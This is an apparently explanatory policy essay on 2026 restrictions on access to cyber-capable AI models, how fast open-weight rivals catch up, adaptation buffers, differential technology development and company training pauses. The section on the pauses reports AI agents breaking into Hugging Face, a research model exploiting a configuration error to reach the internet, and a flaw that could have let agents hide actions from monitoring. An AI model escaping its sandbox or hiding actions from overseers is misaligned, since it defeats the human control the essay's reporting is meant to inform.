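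### From a ban to a list of approved customers

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to named organisations. It also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Approving whole organisations solved much of the nationality problem, because nobody had to check each employee's passport.

The letter didn't cover Fable 5, so for a few days some organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the safer one. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of infrastructure operators more than they trusted safeguards to prevent misuse by millions of strangers.

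The same day, OpenAI limited access to its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), officials had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step but didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

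Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access", with no law, process or oversight. The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Limited group | Not yet released |
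| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list | Approved customers |
| 30 June–9 July | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Approved customers |
| From 9 July | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Public |

### How voluntary was the new process?

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws together. A CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), claimed that officials would also use it to decide which companies got early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the members of their own programmes. One source expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval for each partner.

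The White House denied this, and an official told CNBC that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a developer may have no legal duty to seek approval and still be afraid to refuse a request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the path in the June order. A developer would have to take that seriously after what had happened to Fable 5.

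Trump's own circle was divided too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Sacks warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that other countries didn't follow.

### A framework that few people could read

In late July, developers still didn't know exactly how the White House review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it would really be voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Officials met their 1 August deadline, but according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), they wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House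 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By then the White House had previewed its AI review framework to a selected group of technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories.

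Suppose two companies are each about to finish a model that the framework covers. The large one has seen the rules, so it sends its model to the government a month early and launches on schedule. The small one finds out about the review only when an official calls, and has to pay its staff for a month while the model earns nothing. The June order also creates a problem for developers of open-weight models, because it is designed for models that go first to a few partners, any of whom could pass the weights on.

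The government has good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If the exact test questions were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which capabilities worry American officials. These are reasons to hide the test, but not the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the way to challenge a decision.

Publishing the rules wouldn't remove every advantage large companies have, since they can more easily afford the lawyers and engineers that a review requires. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports a broader warning about regulation from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors.

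### From September to December

The administration then shifted its emphasis towards companies supervising themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the accord's flexibility but complained that companies still didn't know when, how or on what grounds the government could intervene.

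In October Trump created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Officials met the accord's signatories again on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. The deadlines all concern the companies' auditors, controls and boards, so they don't settle who may use a new model.

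BIS took a more conventional approach to a different problem in November, when it issued a public rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a numerical threshold for computing power and a public comment period that runs until 19 January 2027. The licence requirement applies to the chips and related equipment, so the rule does not settle whether sending a prompt to a model can be an export.

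### Checks on the government's power

Commerce could regulate models in a similarly public way. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a temporary control on models that have them. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and it would apply to all of them. Anthropic would go further, agreeing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanting Congress to create a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

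Public rules take time to write, and a serious bypass might not leave officials that long. An emergency power could let them suspend a model at once, but the suspension would lapse after a week or two unless they gave the developer written reasons and persuaded an independent reviewer. With Fable 5, this would have let the government act just as quickly and given Anthropic something more definite to answer than an oral account of the evidence.

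Parties other than the developer also need a way to object. Anthropic could negotiate with senior officials for weeks, but Legion LegalTech had to go to court. A hospital missing from a list of trusted partners might not even learn why, and the June order gives the hospital no right to challenge the decision.

Kessler also told the committee that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. Commerce would therefore face fewer checks in stopping a product with hundreds of millions of users than in deciding on a single licence. Members of both parties questioned him about how his office used its powers. Companies that choose users for their own programmes don't face such questioning unless Congress calls them to testify.

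## How long does a restriction on access hold?

Anthropic's vetting rules and the Commerce Department's letters applied only to particular American models, so they couldn't stop a company in China from training a similar model and publishing the weights. The *catch-up time* is the period between a capability's first appearance and its availability from a source outside the restriction. After that, the extortionist can get the capability without passing an identity check, even if the first developer still vets its own customers carefully.

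### How a restricted capability spreads

Rival laboratories may develop the capability themselves. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and buy similar chips. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

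A restriction on access still holds after a second developer builds an equally capable model if that developer restricts access too, but it ends once a developer publishes the weights of such a model. Suppose three rivals match the flaw-finding model after four, six and nine months. If the first keeps its weights private for a year but the second publishes straight away, the catch-up time is six months. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will publish early. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect controls on the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

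Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, which means training their own model on a restricted model's answers. The United States has accused Moonshot AI of doing this, and The Decoder suggests it may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at other work. Distillation can transfer only what appears in the answers, so if safeguards block most requests for exploits, a rival has few exploits to copy.

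Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training and needs only machines to run the model. Anthropic could cut off the forum members who reportedly got into Mythos Preview, but it couldn't cut off someone with a copy of the weights.

Even without leaks or shortcuts, a capability spreads as it becomes cheaper to build.

### Falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine two trends that reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms reach that level with fewer calculations.

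This has two effects. Under the *access effect*, more people can afford a given capability. Under the *performance effect*, everybody gets a better model for the same money. The laboratories with the largest budgets benefit too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first. A capability can therefore spread quickly while the leaders stay ahead.

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that the cost falls threefold each year.

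| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | What $100 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

A laboratory with $10 million waits about two years and one month for today's capability, while one with $50 million waits less than eight months. By the time either laboratory gets it, the leader can afford something better.

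Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the task. A hospital with this year's model may find its vulnerabilities before an extortionist with last year's model does, but the hospital still has to fix them. A better model also adds little for either side if a cheap one already finds nearly every exploitable flaw in a program.

The example leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which can cost a great deal. It also leaves out the cost of running the model, but this falls too. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of leading models within a year.

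Followers can also move faster than the table implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. The two models score similarly on Epoch's index of general capability. If the computing power needed fell to a third each year, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two years. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned its model to do well on public tests. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat that yearly rate as an upper limit on how fast capabilities spread.

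### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch measured the general gap between open-weight models and the best models of any kind for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

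The test for "significantly better" was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap would have been six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. The index also omits models without enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best models. This omission is a serious problem for studying restrictions, because tightly restricted models may be missing from the data.

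In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer gap, putting the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models overall.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

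AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them may not be able to break into a well-defended company.

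The open-weight models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker can partly make up for a less skilled model by running more attempts, but not if the model fails at the same step every time.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

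| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure how far followers are behind the leaders on average or at one moment, not how long a particular new capability will stay scarce. If a leading model makes an unusually large jump, followers may need longer than usual to match it. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Counting from a model's release also leaves out any time when only its developer could use it.

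### Did rivals catch up with Mythos Preview?

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they might release these models without safeguards against misuse.

At first, open-weight models seemed far behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which came out in July, as well below the leading models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 vulnerabilities. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models,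 although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep drew a similar conclusion about exploit generation in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*: "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

About a month later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons. The delay was short, though, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights afterwards.

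On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By this measure, anyone could download a rough equal of Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, and about three months after the company forecast that this would take 6 to 12 months.

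Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its result supports its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. ExploitBench also covers only one piece of software. Barry's estimate is less dramatic, since six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 3 of 13 attack scenarios, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that memorised code may have inflated some of the model's scores.

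In October Epoch AI also reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. They started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. So GLM-5.3 can do some of what made Mythos Preview worrying, at a price many criminals could afford. It's less clear that it matches Mythos Preview in every respect, or that "many" companies have such models yet.

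How long a restriction holds also depends on which capability one counts. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an April experiment in which the security company AISLE showed small models pieces of code that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight models tested on one famous flaw recognised it, so there was no catch-up time for recognising that flaw in a short extract. But the extract narrowed down where to look. Searching millions of lines of code for a flaw is a different task, and so is writing a reliable exploit.

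Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from *post-training*, the further training that developers do after a model has learned from its main body of data. Scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected". The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so a capable group elsewhere could have tried something similar. A published model's abilities on its release day may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do with it three months later.

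### Adaptation buffers

If restrictions on software capabilities last for months, people can use that time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this limited period an *adaptation buffer*.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building technical safeguards. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause catastrophes and that society isn't ready, but thinks trying to deny them access indefinitely would fail. She distinguishes a *frontier target*, such as the most powerful models at any given time, from a *fixed-capability target*, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can keep track of the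 few groups that build the most powerful models, because building them always takes enormous resources. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to restrict it would have to watch more and more people and eventually police laptops.

Toner would use the buffer to teach the operators of critical services about coming threats, put the best models into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from major attacks. For biological threats, she suggests disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains. Much of this doesn't require AI. Bernardi and colleagues call this *societal adaptation*, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. In the formula for expected harm, it lowers *d* and *L* but doesn't change *N*.

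Delaying wide availability lengthens the buffer, and Toner favours keeping the most capable models private for a while for this reason. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier also lengthens it, because preparation can begin once people see a threat coming. If the water utility needs nine months to replace its old control software and open-weight models catch up in five, it is exposed for four months. A reliable warning four months before the first model appears would close that gap without keeping any model private for longer.

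The delay from a restriction does little good if nobody uses the time, and it also hinders defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. A longer restriction on models like GLM-5.2 would have kept them from Hugging Face as well as from criminals.

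Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Critical services may be too hard to overhaul in time, several threats may arrive at once, or new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 resembles this last possibility. Her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because society has far less experience adapting to those.

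### When is lasting denial worth trying?

The case for lasting denial is strongest where building a defence would take much longer than any likely buffer. Suppose it takes ten years to protect people against a certain engineered virus, but after one year there is wide access to models that can help a novice make it. The buffer then covers a tenth of the time needed. If wide access would create a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, each further year of denial prevents an average of 20,000 deaths, even if the defence is never finished.

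Toner could reply that a government must be able to enforce the denial, which gets harder as the capability gets cheaper. People who count on permanent secrecy may also neglect the defences they will need when secrecy fails. But the example shows that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it doesn't allow enough time for complete protection.

Restrictions on access have lasted longer where a weapon needs a scarce material. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute attributes the success of nuclear non-proliferation partly to the weapons' dependence on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcement required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch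 anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Skill can be scarce as well. Some of it is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Someone who downloads a model that gives good advice on growing a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The model's catch-up time may therefore be short even if the harm it could contribute to remains difficult to cause. Governments can also restrict the other ingredients, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, a measure Toner mentions. But AI could reduce the skill needed. Toner quotes an OpenAI assessment of Deep Research, a research tool from early 2025, which found that OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

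Software has few such barriers. An exploit is code, which people can copy in seconds and use without special materials, and a downloaded model can do much of the skilled work. Chip export controls can slow the groups that train the largest models, but they do little to stop someone from running an older model on hardware they already own.

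## Can the order in which technologies arrive be controlled?

If a restriction on software lasts only a few months, its value depends largely on what people build in that time. The goal of sequencing is to have the protection ready before the danger spreads.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that it's probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial value, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban is especially hard to enforce if the technology doesn't need rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment, because a single violation could be fatal. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order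 in which technologies arrive. He proposed *differential technological development*, the practice of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea more fully and distinguishes technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. The last column of the table applies these categories to software flaws.

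| Kind | What it does | Example | For software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Methods of making a virus spread more easily | A tool that writes exploits |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Locks that stop unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon | Training a model to refuse requests for exploits |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Vaccines | A tool that repairs flaws |
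| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A scanner that returns only repairs |

Order can matter even for a single weapon. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg recounts that the US military resented the locks that the government required on nuclear weapons from the 1960s and was slow to adopt them. The military may even have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often work badly if engineers add them late.

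### What "slower" can mean

People who want a technology to develop more slowly may want different things. *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three of them.

*Ordering* means that a particular protection comes first. Suppose a benchtop DNA printer will be ready in three years, and software that stops it from printing dangerous sequences will be ready in five. A recession that delays both by two years leaves the same two-year gap. Delaying only the printer by two years, or finishing the software two years early, would close the gap.

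*Gradualness* means many small steps instead of a few big jumps. People get more warning and can prepare with a clearer idea of what the technology will look like. For example, scientists could release gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, slowly enough to observe their effects.

*Distance from now* means a later date, which allows time for laws and social norms as well as technical defences. Some scientists want this kind of delay for editing the genes of human embryos. A later date is less targeted than a better order, but it still helps if the one defence everyone was relying on fails.

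### Two conditions for success

Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach requires that people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and that they can change its timing. They find that both are "sometimes viable". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both conditions.

Low-emission energy largely meets them. Burning fossil fuels causes a known harm, and a solar panel that replaces coal power clearly reduces it. People could also change the timing. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price by 89%. Early buyers, who paid for panels before solar power could compete with coal, helped it become competitive sooner.

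However, solar power arrived long after people had built their economies on coal, so it is a substitute catching up. Another 2022 version of the preprint, also called *Differential technology development*, argues that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

The pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, met the condition about timing but did poorly on foresight. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium in 1972. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria but dropped the plan after another scientist raised concerns. A much easier method appeared in 1973, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments voluntarily.

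As far as Grace can tell, everybody complied with the pause. It ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar in California, where attendees wrote safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The pause may still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a seven-month delay, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. But the near absence of danger limits what we can learn from the case. The scientists were considering experiments they could already do, and they deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Grace is unsure whether they would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had been worrying but inconclusive.

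### Collingridge's dilemma

Technologies also tend to be easiest to control before people can foresee their effects. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much depended on cars for such changes to be easy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, emphasises the political difficulty that, by the time experience reveals which controls would help, many groups have an interest in blocking them.

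Collingridge preferred decisions that people could correct later, since he didn't expect better prediction to solve this problem. The ability to correct a decision later is a reason to offer an AI model as a hosted service before publishing its weights.

Sandberg expects prediction to work better when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. For example, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, scientists could tell that it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

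Experts can still miss something important. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

### Speeding up is easier than slowing down

Even when people agree that a technology is dangerous, they may not be able to slow it. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because demand is low. US export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Training a leading AI model takes large facilities, but demand for AI is enormous and developers answer to different governments.

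Slowing is also harder for a statistical reason. Suppose ten laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. The same effect helps protective work, which needs only one supporter. If ten funders each have a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a good defensive project, the chance that at least one funds it is still 97%.

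In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a programme for speeding up defence. He called it *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for other ideas such as decentralisation. It favours technologies that help people resist pandemics, cyberattacks and false information without giving more power to a central authority. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes d/acc as a variation on Bostrom's idea, with less emphasis on slowing the dangerous technologies. The British company Entrepreneur First runs a programme for founders under a similar name, def/acc.

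A programme like this avoids disputes over bans, but it may not be enough. If AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from weeks to hours, a faster repair tool helps only when organisations like the water utility can install the repairs.

### Protective and dangerous work are often the same work

Bostrom and Buterin both assume that people can tell which technologies are protective, but Nielsen (2024) doubts this in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. A shield against nuclear missiles may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation, and its rivals may do something rash before the shield is ready. Even vaccines could help an attacker, who could vaccinate its own side and then spread the disease. Nielsen finds that thoughtful people often call such cases obvious and then disagree about the answer.

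In 2002 Bostrom listed *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies he wanted to come early, because it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as reducing risk, although he has come to think using it for protection might be essential.

Much AI research has the same problem. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but it is also a better product and may be more useful to the extortionist.

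One response is to judge individual projects instead of whole technologies. A funder can't easily decide whether finding software flaws is protective, but it can support a tool that repairs flaws over one that writes exploits. Still, attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers started from such repairs when they built their Firefox exploits, so a good programme would also pay to deliver repairs faster. Nielsen suggests that independent people with different views should regularly reassess whether a line of work reduces risk.

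### The order of release

Developers have more control over when they release a model than over when the underlying technology appears. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

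It's hard to know whether this staged release prevented any harm. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the small versions may have been too weak to attract misuse, or the delay may have helped. Two graduate students had published their own model of the same size in August, so by November OpenAI was withholding very little. If misuse had appeared in June, the company could have held back the larger versions but not recalled the weights it had already published.

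Several developers have since tied release to conditions instead of dates. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, at which the developer must have certain protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model has "High" capability, and during development if it has "Critical" capability.

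Thresholds make forecasting less important, because a developer that can measure danger when it appears doesn't need to predict when a model will become dangerous. But the developer usually writes the test, runs it and decides whether the protections are good enough. A threshold that applies only to release also doesn't prevent harm from a model that its developer is still training or testing.

### The pauses of 2026

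After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models.

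OpenAI used the pause to cut its training environments off from the internet and have teams of AI agents try to break out of them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Later that month, it described the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

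This was sequencing under favourable conditions. Nobody had to predict the danger because it had already appeared, and the same company controlled both the training and the repairs. Outsiders know less about how well the repairs worked. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

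### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

A longer pause is harder for a company to accept because its rivals may keep going. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In the February 2026 version, it dropped the promise to do this alone and no longer committed to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

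A careful developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for six weeks and still keep about three-quarters of its lead. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same pause puts the rival a month in front, perhaps with worse safeguards. But a promise to pause that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

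Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address this problem in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a CBS News interview at the time, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the speed of progress a warning sign. In the essay, he asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Employees of leading laboratories also addressed the subject in an open letter.

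### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second part and announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, which will last at least six weeks. Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety and security work and to make its models' weights harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

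This is a real attempt to change the order, because protective work continues while the next model is delayed. But its effect is limited, because smaller-scale research on new models also continues and will recover some of the lost time. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

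In the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that new products kept coming out on time.

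The newsletter also reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, the company has made larger unilateral sacrifices than the November delay, even though its policy no longer commits it to them.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei wants the US Congress to bind every leading developer, because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to reach them all. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. Outside evaluators would work in each company with the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two further principles: a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier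 more generally.

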